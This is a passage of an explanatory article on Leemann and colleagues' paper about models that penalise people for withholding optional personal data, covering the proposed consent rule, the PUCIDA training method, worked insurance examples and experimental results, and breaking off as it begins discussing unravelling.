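# Gjergji Kasneci and Tobias Leemann on Optional Personal Data and User Consent

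## How a model learns from a refusal to share data

*I Prefer Not To Say* (2022) is a machine learning paper by Tobias Leemann, Martin Pawelczyk, Christian Thomas Eberle and Gjergji Kasneci. It is about automated systems that price insurance or score applicants and let people withhold some of their personal data. People who refuse to share data often differ, as a group, from people who agree. A model trained on past cases can pick up that difference and apply it to everyone who refuses, though they may assume that withholding data prevents the system from using any information about the matter. The authors propose a rule against this and a way to train models that follow it.

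Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) published the final version of their paper in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in the track on safe, robust and responsible AI. Kasneci has been Professor of Responsible Data Science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2023 and works on transparency, robustness, bias and fairness in machine learning, according to TUM's profile *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. From 2017 to 2022 he was chief technology officer of SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. Leemann wrote a doctoral thesis under Kasneci at the University of Tübingen and defended it in March 2025. TUM's page *Tobias Leemann* lists explainable AI and privacy-preserving machine learning as Leemann's main research fields and names Leemann and Pawelczyk as joint first authors of the paper.

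### The insurer and the fitness app

The paper's running example is a health insurer. Every applicant fills in a form with a few compulsory items, such as state of residence and choice of plan. These are the base features. The insurer also offers an optional fitness app that collects data on the customer's physical condition, which may change their premium. Leemann and colleagues point out that major health insurers in Australia already run such schemes. The fitness score from the app is an optional feature, meaning a piece of data that a user may give or withhold. Customers who give it are sharers, and those who withhold it are non-sharers. The insurer is the decision maker, the organisation that uses the model.

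Sharers want the insurer to use the extra data so that their estimate is more accurate. Non-sharers want an estimate made without it and accept that this will be rougher, but they do not accept any other systematic disadvantage. The insurer wants the most accurate predictions it can get at the lowest cost, while obeying the law and respecting its customers' privacy.

People refuse for different reasons, and the paper discusses several in an appendix. A customer may think, rightly or wrongly, that the data have no bearing on the decision. Another may worry that the insurer will leak the data or pass them on. A third may expect the data to make the price worse. The model treats them all the same because it receives only a blank where the score should be. If enough of the blanks come from unfit customers, the customer who was only worried about leaks gets the same quote as they do.

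The blanks may well be informative. The authors cite evidence that smartwatch wearers are more likely to exercise than other people, and fitter customers usually cost an insurer less. So an insurer can infer something about how fit a customer is likely to be just from whether they took up the app.

### What training does with a blank

Let b stand for a customer's base features and z for their true fitness score, whether or not the insurer sees it. Availability, A, is 1 if the customer shares the score and 0 if not. Y is the outcome to predict, which in this example is the cost of the customer's treatment. The authors assume that any data customers share is true.

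Training a model means adjusting it until its predictions on past records are as close as possible to the known outcomes. The measure of how far off they are is the loss. Here it is mostly the squared error: take the difference between prediction and outcome, and square it. If a model must give one prediction to a whole group of customers, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the group's average outcome. For customers with base features b this average is E[Y | b], read as "the expected value of Y given b". It is the best available guess for someone about whom the insurer knows b and nothing else. (The paper's results cover other convex losses too, for which some other kind of best guess takes the place of the average.)

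Kasneci and Leemann compare two models. The base model learns only from the base features, so it should predict E[Y | b] for a customer with features b. The full model learns from all the features, including the fitness score. Most models cannot handle missing values, so the full model needs a filler value for customers who don't share their score. This is commonly zero, but it can also be the mean or median score.

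The example has three customers who live in New South Wales and hold the basic plan. Two share their fitness scores and one does not. The table gives their treatment costs and the quote each model would produce for them, assuming the full model is flexible enough to fit the records exactly.

| Fitness score | Availability A | Treatment cost | Full model | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
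| 87% | 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| 92% | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| withheld | 0 | $64,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 |

The base model cannot distinguish the three, so its quote for each is the average, (3,000 + 5,000 + 64,000) / 3 = 24,000 dollars. The full model can, and its quote for the non-sharer is 64,000 dollars. The non-sharer gave the insurer the same information in both cases, so the extra 40,000 dollars comes from the blank answer.

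In this example, nearly all of the full model's improvement over the base model comes from knowing who refused to share, and almost none from the fitness scores themselves. In thousands of dollars, the base model's errors are 21, 19 and 40, and their squares add up to 2,402. The full model reduces this total to zero. A model that is given who shared but not their scores would predict 4, their average, for both sharers and 64 for the non-sharer, which reduces the total to 2. The numbers are made up (the fitter of the two sharers even costs more), but they show why ordinary training tends to rely on availability whenever it is informative. Training minimises loss, and here nothing else in the data reduces the loss by as much.

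With a single non-sharer, the figure of 64,000 is one person's medical bill. A real insurer would have thousands of customers on the same plan in the same state, and the full model's quote to a non-sharer would approach the average cost of the non-sharers among them, E[Y | b, A = 0]. The base model's quote is a mix of the two groups' averages, weighted by their size:

E[Y | b] = P(A = 1 | b) · E[Y | b, A = 1] + P(A = 0 | b) · E[Y | b, A = 0]

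Subtract this from E[Y | b, A = 0], and what remains is the penalty for refusing:

penalty = P(A = 1 | b) · (E[Y | b, A = 0] − E[Y | b, A = 1])

In the example, two thirds of the customers share their data. Non-sharers average 64,000 and sharers 4,000, so the penalty is two thirds of the 60,000 difference, the same 40,000 as before. The formula also implies that if more customers take up the app while the two averages stay the same, the penalty for those who still refuse grows. If non-sharers were cheaper to treat than sharers, the full model would give them a discount instead.

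### Why deleting the availability column does not help

Deleting the column that records A does not keep that information from the model, because the filler value also carries it. Suppose the insurer fills the blank with zero. No sharer has a fitness score of zero, so a score of zero identifies the same customers as A = 0, and the model can learn from it just as easily. Even a straight line fitted to the three customers' scores and costs, with zero as the third score, gives the non-sharer a quote of about 63,900 dollars.

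A less conspicuous filler helps only if the model is simple. Filling the blank with the mean of the two sharers' scores, 89.5%, prevents a straight-line model from singling out the non-sharer. It quotes that customer 24,000, the same as the base model. But it quotes the sharers 23,000 and 25,000, when they cost 3,000 and 5,000, so they gain almost nothing by sharing their data. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can isolate a narrow band around 89.5% and again quote the non-sharer 64,000.

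### When a refusal carries no information

The full model does no harm only when people withhold at random given their base features. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", a term from a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. The chance of a blank may depend on b, but among customers with the same b it must not depend on the fitness score or the treatment cost. For instance, holders of the basic plan may refuse twice as often as holders of the gold plan, as long as the refusers on each plan are as fit and as costly as the sharers on that plan.

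Leemann and colleagues derive the result with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cost y for a non-sharer with base features b:

p(y | b, A = 0) = p(y | b) · p(A = 0 | b, y) / p(A = 0 | b)

If refusal does not depend on cost once b is known, then p(A = 0 | b, y) equals p(A = 0 | b). The two cancel, leaving p(y | b). Non-sharers then have the same spread of costs as everyone with their base features, so their average is E[Y | b], and a perfectly trained full model quotes them what the base model would. No correction is necessary. (This is a statement about the whole population. In a sample of three, a flexible model would still memorise the one large bill.)

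The fitness app probably doesn't meet this condition, because people know roughly how fit they are and can guess what the insurer will do with the answer. The same goes for a test score that an applicant may leave off a form.

### Two objections to the inference

Non-sharers do cost more in the example, and an insurer's job is to estimate costs, so one could argue that the full model is right. Leemann and colleagues have two objections to this argument.

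One of Kasneci and Leemann's objections is that the insurer derives a private fact the customer chose not to disclose. They appeal to the "right to reasonable inferences" that the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued for in 2019. A defender of the insurer might answer that the model learns nothing about this particular customer and uses a group average, as it does when it prices by state. For Kasneci and Leemann, the difference is that the customer consented to the use of their state of residence in the decision but withheld the fitness score.

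One of the paper's technical assumptions makes this objection stronger than it may look. Kasneci and Leemann assume that, once b and z are known, the decision to share has no further bearing on cost. Refusing an app, for example, does not make anyone ill. A blank can then help to predict cost only because it is a clue to z, so any accuracy the model gains from the blank comes from estimating what the customer kept back. In practice the assumption may not hold exactly. People who refuse might also be more cautious, for instance, and have fewer accidents than their fitness would suggest. The insurer would then learn about their caution from the blank as well, which they would not have consented to either.

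The other objection is that customers have to pay for privacy. The third customer's quote was 24,000 dollars before the insurer launched the app and 64,000 dollars afterwards, although the customer did nothing except decline an offer. The authors regard such a price as coercive and add that many countries have laws against it.

If non-sharers happened to be the healthier group, the inference would lower their premium, leaving only the objection about consent. Kasneci and Leemann's final rule addresses that objection by barring the model from using the refusal at all, even where doing so would benefit the non-sharer.

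### From college admission to insurance

The first version of the argument, listed by the NeurIPS conference in 2022 as *I Prefer not to Say – Operationalizing Fair and User-guided Data Minimization*, was about fairness. It drew on data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect only data that are adequate and relevant to their purpose, and proposed to let each user judge what is relevant. The example was a college that made SAT scores optional. The college had admitted two of three applicants with the same grades and degree, and rejected the third, who had withheld the optional information. The full model gave the rejected applicant a score of 0, while the base model gave two thirds.

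At that stage the authors called their rule Optional Feature Fairness and gave it three requirements. A model should not penalize non-sharers for refusing (Non-Penalization). It should make proper use of what sharers provide, so that people have a reason to share (Incentivization). Its expected loss should be no higher than that of the best base model (Predictive Non-Degradation). In January 2023 they changed the paper's title to a question about whether users are penalized for protecting their personal data.

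The final version moved to insurance and replaced fairness with consent. Insurance suits the argument better in at least one respect, because there is a premium from before the app existed, so it is clear what a non-sharer stands to lose. The appendix still introduces the three insurance customers as "the example of college admission" and calls the one with the 64,000-dollar bill a candidate. The formula at the centre of the proposal hardly changed between the versions, but the reasoning that leads to it did. The final version has two requirements where the first had three: the model may not use the refusal, and within that limit it should have the lowest possible loss. Predictive Non-Degradation then follows from these two.

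## The proposed rule and why existing fairness criteria do not supply it

A ban on using a person's refusal to share data needs a careful definition, because a model can use the refusal without receiving it as an input. Leemann and colleagues call their definition the Availability Inference Restriction (AIR).

### The restriction

AIR has two parts. The prediction for a non-sharer must come from a function g of the base features alone, and g must not be too accurate. Its average loss on the non-sharers may not be lower than that of the best possible base model, f*:

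E[L(g(B), Y) | A = 0] ≥ E[L(f*(B), Y) | A = 0]

Here L is the loss and B denotes the base features of a randomly drawn customer. When L is the squared error, f*(b) is the average E[Y | b].

The input requirement would achieve little without the accuracy requirement. An insurer could write a separate price list for non-sharers and set g(b) to E[Y | b, A = 0], the average cost of non-sharers with features b. Prices on the list would depend only on state and plan, but the insurer would use the refusal to decide who gets the list, so the quotes would match the full model's, including the one for 64,000 dollars.

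AIR requires a minimum amount of error on the non-sharers because f* already makes the best use of b for customers in general. A function of b that beats f* on the non-sharers must use information about how they differ from other people with the same base features, and the non-sharers never supplied that information. In the running example, the base model misses the third customer's bill by 40,000 dollars, so AIR forbids any quote that comes closer.

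In an appendix, Leemann and colleagues derive the same inequality from information theory. They start with yes-or-no outcomes and take it as clear that a model predicting with p(Y | b), the probabilities for everyone with features b, is acceptable, while one predicting with p(Y | b, A = 0) is not. They then rule out every model that is closer to p(Y | b, A = 0) than p(Y | b) is. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no predictions, minus a term that depends only on the true probabilities. That term cancels from both sides of the inequality, which leaves AIR with cross-entropy as its loss. For squared error and other losses, they substitute the new loss into the inequality. The derivation does not cover those cases, so AIR rests there on the argument about extra knowledge.

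### The formula for one optional feature

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a model with the lowest loss among all those that satisfy AIR. For the squared error it is:

- f(b, a = 0) = E[Y | b] for a non-sharer
- f(b, a = 1, z) = E[Y | b, A = 1, z] for a sharer

Under Protected User Consent (PUC) with a single optional feature, a person who doesn't share it gets the best estimate for people with the same base features, whether or not those people shared it. A person who shares it gets the best estimate from all the data they gave. The paper also extends PUC to several optional features.

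The proof splits a model's expected loss into its loss on sharers and its loss on non-sharers, each weighted by the size of the group. Predictions for one group do not affect the loss on the other, so the two can be minimised separately. AIR does not restrict predictions for sharers, so the best prediction for them is the best guess given all their data. For non-sharers, the lowest loss AIR allows is that of f*, which the base model's prediction achieves.

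The formula for sharers includes A = 1, so a model may still use the fact that someone shared. In theory this makes no difference, because the authors assume that the decision to share has no bearing of its own on cost. If the assumption fails, and people who choose to use the app are also more careful than their scores suggest, their predicted costs will be lower as a result.

Predictive Non-Degradation follows in much the same way. Non-sharers get the base model's prediction, so their loss is the same as under the base model. For sharers, PUC gives the best possible prediction from b and z together, which cannot have a higher expected loss than a prediction from b alone. The overall expected loss is the average of the two groups' losses weighted by group size, so it is at most the base model's.

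For the three customers, with bills in thousands of dollars, PUC lowers the total squared error from the base model's 2,402 to 1,600, while the full model's total is 0. PUC quotes the two sharers their exact costs, so its only error is 40, on the non-sharer. Leemann and colleagues conclude that a decision maker can benefit from additional data while respecting consent. PUC does improve on the insurer's old base model, but it is less accurate than the full model, which the insurer could build if nothing stopped it. The guarantee also applies to expected loss when the averages are known exactly, so a model trained on limited records may not meet it.

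### Quotes that AIR fails to rule out

The model in Theorem 1 has minimal loss, but other models can have the same loss because AIR requires a minimum error without limiting the price. A quote of 104,000 dollars differs from the third customer's bill by 40,000, just as a quote of 24,000 does, so it satisfies the inequality with the same loss.

The authors do not examine this case, but the algebra is simple. Write m for E[Y | b] and m₀ for E[Y | b, A = 0]. If the insurer quotes q to every non-sharer with features b, its expected squared error on them is

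Var(Y | b, A = 0) + (q − m₀)²

The variance does not depend on q, so the loss is the same at equal distances above and below m₀. It matches the base model's loss at q = m and at q = 2m₀ − m. In the example, these values are 24 and 2 · 64 − 24 = 104. The insurer could therefore charge the non-sharer 40,000 dollars more than the full model would and still have the lowest loss that AIR permits.

Another gap arises because the inequality averages over all non-sharers. The paper's sample data include a non-sharer in Queensland on the gold plan who costs 17,000 dollars, and nobody else in the sample has those base features. If the sample is the whole population, the base model quotes this customer 17,000, with no error, and quotes the non-sharer in New South Wales 24,000, with a squared error of 1,600. If the insurer instead quotes them 57,000 and 64,000, the squared errors become 1,600 and 0,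 so the total is unchanged and AIR still holds. Both customers would pay 40,000 dollars more than under the base model, and one of them would pay exactly the penalty AIR is supposed to prevent.

Neither problem affects the PUC formula, which prescribes E[Y | b] for every set of base features. The formula selects the protective quote, but AIR combined with optimality does not. An auditor who checked a model only by its loss on non-sharers would pass the 104,000-dollar quote. The simplest repair is to require that non-sharers get the base model's prediction for every b. The definition would then already include most of what Theorem 1 proves about non-sharers.

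### Availability as a protected attribute

Research on algorithmic fairness has many criteria for comparing a model's treatment of two groups, usually defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. In an appendix, Leemann and colleagues go through the main criteria, treating availability as the protected attribute and non-sharers as the disadvantaged group, and reject them all.

Fairness through unawareness only requires deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, which does not work for availability because of the filler value.

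Statistical parity requires the same proportion of favourable decisions among sharers and non-sharers, regardless of what else may differ between them. Suppose holders of the basic plan refuse the app more often than holders of the gold plan and also cost more to treat. To equalise the proportions for sharers and non-sharers, the insurer would have to offset part of the plan's effect, even though every customer had provided their plan type for the decision. It might also have to hold sharers to a stricter standard than non-sharers.

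Other criteria compare error rates. Suppose a college predicts which applicants are qualified. Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same proportion of qualified applicants in each group, and equalized odds also requires it to accept the same proportion of unqualified ones. An optional test score helps the college tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones, so its decisions should be more accurate for applicants who share their scores. The authors argue that equal rates would force the college to reject qualified sharers whom it could have recognised. For equalized odds, this follows whenever the model is more accurate for sharers. Under equal opportunity, the college could instead admit non-sharers more leniently until it accepts the same proportion of qualified applicants from both groups, though it would also accept more unqualified non-sharers. The authors do not discuss this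 option. It would mean that non-sharers no longer get the best estimate from the data they provided.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define "similar". If customers with the same base features count as identical, all three customers must get the same quote and the fitness score becomes useless. The authors add that any other definition would still limit how far the score could move the quote. A loose enough definition would remove that limit in practice, but it would also let the insurer penalize customers for refusing to share their score.

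The authors also ran a test on synthetic data with two base features and one optional feature. They trained three random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees: one with no constraint, one under statistical parity and one under equalized odds. They compared each model's predicted probabilities with those of a reference that used only what each person had provided. All three models could penalize non-sharers, although the constraints substantially narrowed the gaps they were designed to close. A fourth model, trained to follow PUC, showed no systematic bias. The test used only one artificial dataset and left out conditional statistical parity, the criterion closest to what the authors want.

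### Conditional statistical parity

Conditional statistical parity requires that, among people with the same base features, the average prediction be the same for sharers and non-sharers. If the insurer gives every sharer the best estimate, those estimates average to E[Y | b, A = 1], so each non-sharer must get that figure too. The third customer's quote falls to 4,000 dollars, the mean of the two sharers' bills.

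That quote satisfies AIR because it is 60,000 dollars too low. The insurer would be pricing non-sharers as if they were as fit as the people who took up the app, which it has no reason to believe. The customer with the 92% score would pay 5,000 dollars after sharing it and 4,000 after refusing. The squared error is 60² = 3,600, well above the base model's 2,402, so the insurer would predict better if it scrapped the app.

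The insurer can also meet the criterion by giving sharers less accurate quotes. The base model does this by quoting everyone the same amount. The paper does not work out the best compromise for the three customers, which is to quote the sharers 23,000 and 25,000 dollars and the non-sharer 24,000. The straight-line model with the mean score as filler gives the same quotes. Their total squared error is 2,400, only 2 lower than the base model's.

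| Rule | Quotes to the sharers | Quote to the non-sharer | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | $3,000 and $5,000 | $64,000 | 0 |
| PUC | $3,000 and $5,000 | $24,000 | 1,600 |
| Conditional statistical parity, lowest total error | $23,000 and $25,000 | $24,000 | 2,400 |
| Base model | $24,000 and $24,000 | $24,000 | 2,402 |
| Conditional statistical parity, best estimates for sharers | $3,000 and $5,000 | $4,000 | 3,600 |

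Leemann and colleagues prove with a counterexample that a model that meets this criterion and gives sharers the best estimates can be worse than the base model. Everyone in the example has the same base features, and a proportion α of them share, with α between 0 and 1. All sharers have outcome 1 and all non-sharers have outcome 0. The base model predicts α for everyone, so its expected squared error is (1 − α)α² + α(1 − α)² = α(1 − α). The parity model predicts 1 for everyone, so its error is 1 − α, which is larger. If half the people share, the two losses are 0.25 and 0.5. With cross-entropy, the parity model's loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the non-sharers' outcome.

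The counterexample conflicts with the paper's assumption about sharing and outcomes, because its outcome depends on availability and its hidden feature is useless. The authors seem to have kept it from an earlier version, whose problem statement did not include the assumption. An easy repair is to let the hidden feature z equal the outcome and let people share only when it is 1. Availability then adds no information once z is known, as the assumption requires, and all the losses stay the same. PUC would predict 1 for sharers and α for non-sharers, with an expected squared error of (1 − α)α², or 0.125 if half the people share.

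### What research on missing data measures instead

Leemann and colleagues distinguish their aim from fairness with respect to a sensitive attribute, which recent work on missing data and fairness still pursues. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, removed values from three widely used datasets on credit risk, criminal justice and income. They tried several ways of handling the missing values and measured the gaps between privileged and unprivileged groups in favourable predictions and error rates. The reason values were missing made little difference to these gaps. Deleting every incomplete record gave the fairest results on average, but an insurer cannot delete the record of a customer who is waiting for a quote.

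Bhatti and colleagues note that disadvantaged people may withhold an answer on purpose if they expect it to lead to unfair treatment. But their measures compare demographic groups, and a model can do well on these while mistreating everyone who declines to answer. An earlier study they review, by Fernando and colleagues (2021), found the smallest demographic gap among records with missing values and concluded that those records were fairer. Bhatti and colleagues object that the gap may have been small because favourable outcomes were rarer in those records for both groups. In the extreme case, a model that rejected everyone who withheld an answer would show no demographic gap among them.

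*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys methods intended to treat groups fairly when demographic information is missing and a person's group may be unknown. PUC does not provide this protection. If state of residence or choice of plan is correlated with race, E[Y | b] will reflect that correlation, and quotes may differ by race among both sharers and non-sharers.

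## Training a model to ignore the refusal, and how well it works

With one optional feature, an insurer could follow PUC by running two models. A base model trained on all customers would quote the non-sharers, and a model trained on the sharers' complete records would quote the sharers. This becomes impractical with more optional features, because customers can share any combination of them. With five features, the insurer would need 32 models, one for each combination. Leemann and colleagues instead alter the training data so that a single model learns the right prediction for every combination.

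### PUC with several optional features

Suppose the insurer also accepts the results of voluntary medical tests, and a customer shares a fitness score of 87% but no test results. Under PUC, their quote is the average cost of everyone with the same base features who shared a score of 87%, whether or not they also shared test results, so the missing results don't affect the quote.

Write I for the set of optional features a person shares and z_I for their values. For the squared error, the rule is

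f(b, a, z) = E[Y | b, A_I = 1, Z_I = z_I]

The condition A_I = 1 limits the average to people who shared at least the features in I. For someone who shares nothing, I is empty and the formula reduces to E[Y | b].

The paper presents this formula as a definition. It proves optimality and Predictive Non-Degradation only for one optional feature, and with three, Predictive Non-Degradation can fail. For example, suppose five customers have the same base features and there are three optional tests. Two customers pass all three tests, share all the results and cost $5,000 each. The other three each pass a different single test, share only that result and cost $20,000 each.

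The base model quotes everyone the average, $14,000. In thousands of dollars, its squared errors are 81 for each of the two healthy customers and 36 for each of the other three, 270 in total. PUC quotes the healthy customers their exact costs. Each of the other three shared one pass and is quoted the average for everyone who shared a pass on that test, (20 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 10. That is 10 too low, because the two healthy customers pull down all three averages. The three squared errors of 100 add up to 300, so the insurer would predict better without the tests. The example satisfies the paper's assumption that sharing has no bearing of its own on cost, since the test results fully determine the cost.

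### How PUCIDA changes the training data

The training method is called PUC-inducing data augmentation (PUCIDA). With one optional feature, it adds a copy of each sharer's record with the optional data removed. The three customers' records become five:

| Record | Fitness score | Treatment cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87% | $3,000 |
| Copy | withheld | $3,000 |
| Original | 92% | $5,000 |
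| Copy | withheld | $5,000 |
| Original | withheld | $64,000 |

The records without a score now average $24,000, which is the quote PUC requires for the non-sharer. A flexible model trained on all five records still quotes the sharers $3,000 and $5,000. Its input still shows who withheld their score, but among customers with the same base features, withholding it no longer helps predict cost.

A person who shares k optional features needs 2^k versions of their record, one for each subset of what they shared. To avoid listing them all, Leemann and colleagues also give a random version of the method:

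1. Give each record a weight of 2^k, where k is the number of optional features the person shared.
2. Draw records with probability proportional to their weights. In each drawn record, delete every shared feature with probability one half, independently of the others.
3. Train any model on the resulting records in the usual way.

The weights offset the deletions. In the example, each sharer has a weight of 2 and loses their score half the time, so on average they count once among the records without a score. The non-sharer has a weight of 1 and also counts once, so these records again average $24,000. Without the weights, each sharer would count half as much as the non-sharer. The average would be (1,500 + 2,500 + 64,000) / 2 = 34,000 dollars, and the non-sharer would still face a penalty of $10,000.

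The same cancellation works for any number of features. A person who shared k features has a weight of 2^k, and each subset of those features remains after the deletions with probability 1/2^k, so every version of their record counts once. The altered records that show exactly the features in I come from everyone who shared at least those features, which is the group PUC averages over. This is why the model with the lowest loss on the altered data is the PUC model for the original population (Theorem 3 of the paper).

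PUCIDA works only if the model can distinguish a blank from a real value. The paper's implementation fills blanks with zero, which is harmless for a fitness score. But if the optional feature is a person's number of prior offences, zero is also a common true answer. The model then needs a separate input for whether the number was given, or it will average people who withheld the number with people who have a clean record.

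### How many records the method needs

Theorem 3 assumes unlimited data. Theorem 4 deals with a finite number of records, N, drawn from the altered data. It bounds the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the ideal PUC predictions, which the authors call the squared PUC-gap:

squared PUC-gap ≤ 2^r · |X|² · (σ² + μ²) / N + a remainder that shrinks as 1/N²

Here r is the number of optional features and |X| is the number of different inputs the model could receive. σ² is the largest variance the outcome can have for any single input, and μ² is the largest squared average of the outcome for any single input. With ten times as many records, the main term is a tenth as large.

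Leemann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. The data had five base features and three optional ones, all yes-or-no. An optional feature can also be blank, so there are 2⁵ · 3³ = 864 possible inputs. With 50,000 records, the fraction in front of the bracket is 8 · 864² / 50,000, or about 119, and the bracket is roughly 1 for these data. A squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. Bringing the main term down to 1 would take about six million records.

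In the test, 50,000 records were plenty to bring the gaps close to zero for all five types of model: single decision trees, random forests, two other tree-based methods and a neural network. As the sample grew, the gaps shrank at about the rate the theorem gives.

The bound is loose partly because its proof uses a wasteful estimator. The estimator splits the records into one batch per possible input and estimates each input's average only from the records in its batch that match that input. With 50,000 records, each batch holds 57, few of which match. Practical models can use every record and learn from similar inputs.

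The synthetic data violate one of the paper's assumptions because whether a feature is missing depends directly on the outcome. One feature, for example, is blank in 92% of cases with outcome 0 and 34.5% of cases with outcome 1. Availability therefore predicts the outcome even when the feature's true value is known. The test of PUCIDA is still valid because Theorem 3 does not need this assumption.

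### Eight datasets without real refusals

The other experiments used eight existing datasets of 368 to 22,272 records and random forests with default settings. Blanks were filled with zero, and results were averaged over five runs, each with a different random fifth of the data held back for testing.

Six of the datasets had no suitable missing values, so the authors removed some. The chance of removal rose or fell smoothly with the feature's value, so that unfavourable values were more likely to be missing. In COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida, people with more prior offences were more likely to have that number removed. The simulation therefore made non-sharers the worse-off group from the start, so the full model could be expected to penalise them. The size of the penalty depends on how steep a curve the authors chose.

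The other two datasets also have missing values, but not because anyone declined to share data. One covers horses with colic, and some of its records omit the appearance of fluid from the abdomen. The other contains measurements from a water treatment plant.

The authors included a dataset labelled "insurance" to link the experiments to their running example. According to OpenML (2022), the platform that hosts it, the dataset covers married women in the United States in 1993, and the outcome to predict is their weekly working hours, not premiums or treatment costs. The optional feature in the experiment is years of potential work experience.

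### The penalty and its removal

The table shows the average predictions for non-sharers. For the first five datasets, the figures are the percentage of non-sharers for whom the model predicted the favourable outcome. For the last three, they are the average predicted value as a percentage of the base model's.

| Dataset | Optional feature | Base model | Full model | PUCIDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
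| Diabetes | Glucose level | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| COMPAS | Prior offences | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | Education | 13.9% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Water treatment | Oxygen demand | 87.1% | 84.5% | 87.4% |
| Horse colic | Abdominal fluid | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Income | Weekly working hours | 100% | 81.2% | 101.2% |
| California house prices | Median income | 100% | 94.4% | 103.8% |
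| "Insurance" (working hours) | Work experience | 100% | 94.8% | 100.1% |

The full model gave non-sharers worse predictions in all eight datasets, although the difference for the water plant is smaller than the variation between runs. PUCIDA removed nearly all of the penalty, but it overshot by 3.8% for California house prices, well outside the variation between runs. The paper's statement that non-sharers' outcomes can be almost 20% worse than their base data justify comes from the 18.8% drop in predicted income. That drop may not mean 18.8% fewer dollars, because incomes were put on a logarithmic scale before training.

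On COMPAS, the full model was wrong about 41.5% of the non-sharers, compared with 44.5% for both the base model and PUCIDA. Using the refusal reduced errors by three percentage points and favourable predictions by eighteen. If every changed prediction went from favourable to unfavourable, the full model was wrong about roughly four in ten of the people who lost a favourable prediction.

Filling the blanks with the mean or median hardly changed these penalties, as one would expect from models flexible enough to pick out the filler value. With gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the full model's penalty on COMPAS grew to 41.5 points. (The paper's error rates for gradient boosting are identical, digit for digit, to those for a forest of 500 trees, so one set is presumably a copying mistake.)

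### What the decision maker and the sharers get

The authors also measured accuracy for everyone together in two experiments. In the first, people withheld data according to the smooth curve. In the second, people withheld strategically. To simulate this, the authors trained a model on the complete data and deleted a person's optional value wherever that model's prediction was less favourable than the base model's. They also capped PUCIDA's predictions so that sharing could never make anyone worse off.

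In the strategic experiment on the diabetes data, the base model misclassified 29.3% of people, PUCIDA 26.6% and the full model 23.4%. PUCIDA therefore improved on the base model by 2.7 percentage points, which is 46% of the full model's 5.9-point improvement. The table shows this share for all six datasets, calculated from the paper's error figures.

| Dataset | Share of improvement kept, smooth curve | Share of improvement kept, strategic |
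| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 68% | 46% |
| COMPAS | 76% | 33% |
| Adult | 64% | 9% |
| Income | 67% | 41% |
| California house prices | 69% | 37% |
| "Insurance" | 58% | 32% |

PUCIDA beat the base model every time, in line with Predictive Non-Degradation. Leemann and colleagues call the loss of accuracy relative to the full model moderate. That fits the smooth-curve results, but under strategic withholding PUCIDA achieved less than half of the possible improvement on every dataset. Strategic refusals are more informative, so ignoring them reduces accuracy more. The comparison also assumes that people would keep withholding the same data from a full model that penalized them for it.

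Sharers lost very little accuracy with PUCIDA compared with the full model. When withholding followed the smooth curve, the error rate for sharers in the diabetes data was 24.8% with the base model, 20.2% with PUCIDA and 19.9% with the full model. For income, house prices and working hours, PUCIDA was slightly more accurate for sharers than the full model. In theory the two should give sharers identical predictions, so these differences come from limited data and imperfect training.

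With two to five optional features per dataset, listing every version of each record made the training data 2.2 to 7.9 times as large. Random forests trained on the enlarged data outperformed the base model in all six cases. The random version of PUCIDA kept the data at its original size and did even better on income and working hours, but it was slightly worse than the base model on California house prices.

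### Models that PUCIDA does not suit

The authors present PUCIDA as a method for any type of model, but some results in their appendix limit this claim. When they restricted the forest's trees to a depth of four, so that each tree applied at most four tests before making a prediction, PUCIDA overcorrected. On COMPAS, the base model predicted the favourable outcome for 65.8% of non-sharers and PUCIDA for 80.0%, an overshoot of 14.2 points. PUCIDA's error rate for non-sharers was 50.4%, against 44.0% for the base model. It also overshot by 5.4 points on diabetes and 8.6% on income.

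Leemann and colleagues write that none of the alternative settings changed the results qualitatively. This is true of the full model's penalty, but PUCIDA's correction clearly changed. They don't explain the overshoot. A likely cause is that a shallow tree can make only a few splits, so each split on the optional feature leaves one fewer for the base features. Predictions for non-sharers then move towards the general average, which is more favourable to them than their own base features would justify. Theorem 3 applies to the model with the lowest possible loss, and a shallow tree may be far from that model.

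Using two separate models would avoid this problem when there is only one optional feature, because people who do not share it would get the base model's prediction. The experiments do not test that option, so they do not show whether PUCIDA has any advantage over it in this simplest case.

Extra trees, a variant of random forests with more randomly chosen splits, had trouble predicting California house prices when four features were optional. The squared error, multiplied by 100, was 5.8 for the base model, 7.9 with PUCIDA on the enlarged data, and 9.2 with PUCIDA on data of the original size. The full model's error was also higher than the base model's, at 7.0, so extra trees seem to have handled the blanks badly even in ordinary training.

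The authors have published their code, but no replication, practical use or extension of PUCIDA seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

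## Who pays for the protection, and what the law requires

Under PUC, a customer who doesn't share optional data pays the average cost of everyone with the same base features. People who know they will cost more than that save money by not sharing, so customers who care mainly about price will share their data only if it lowers their premium. If the insurer can respond by raising premiums for those who don't share, economic theory predicts that nearly everyone will end up sharing.

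### Unravelling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument separately in 1981, and economists now call the process unravelling. Suppose five customers have the same base features and will cost the insurer $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Each can prove their cost by sharing a fitness score, and the insurer charges everyone who doesn't share one the average cost of that group.

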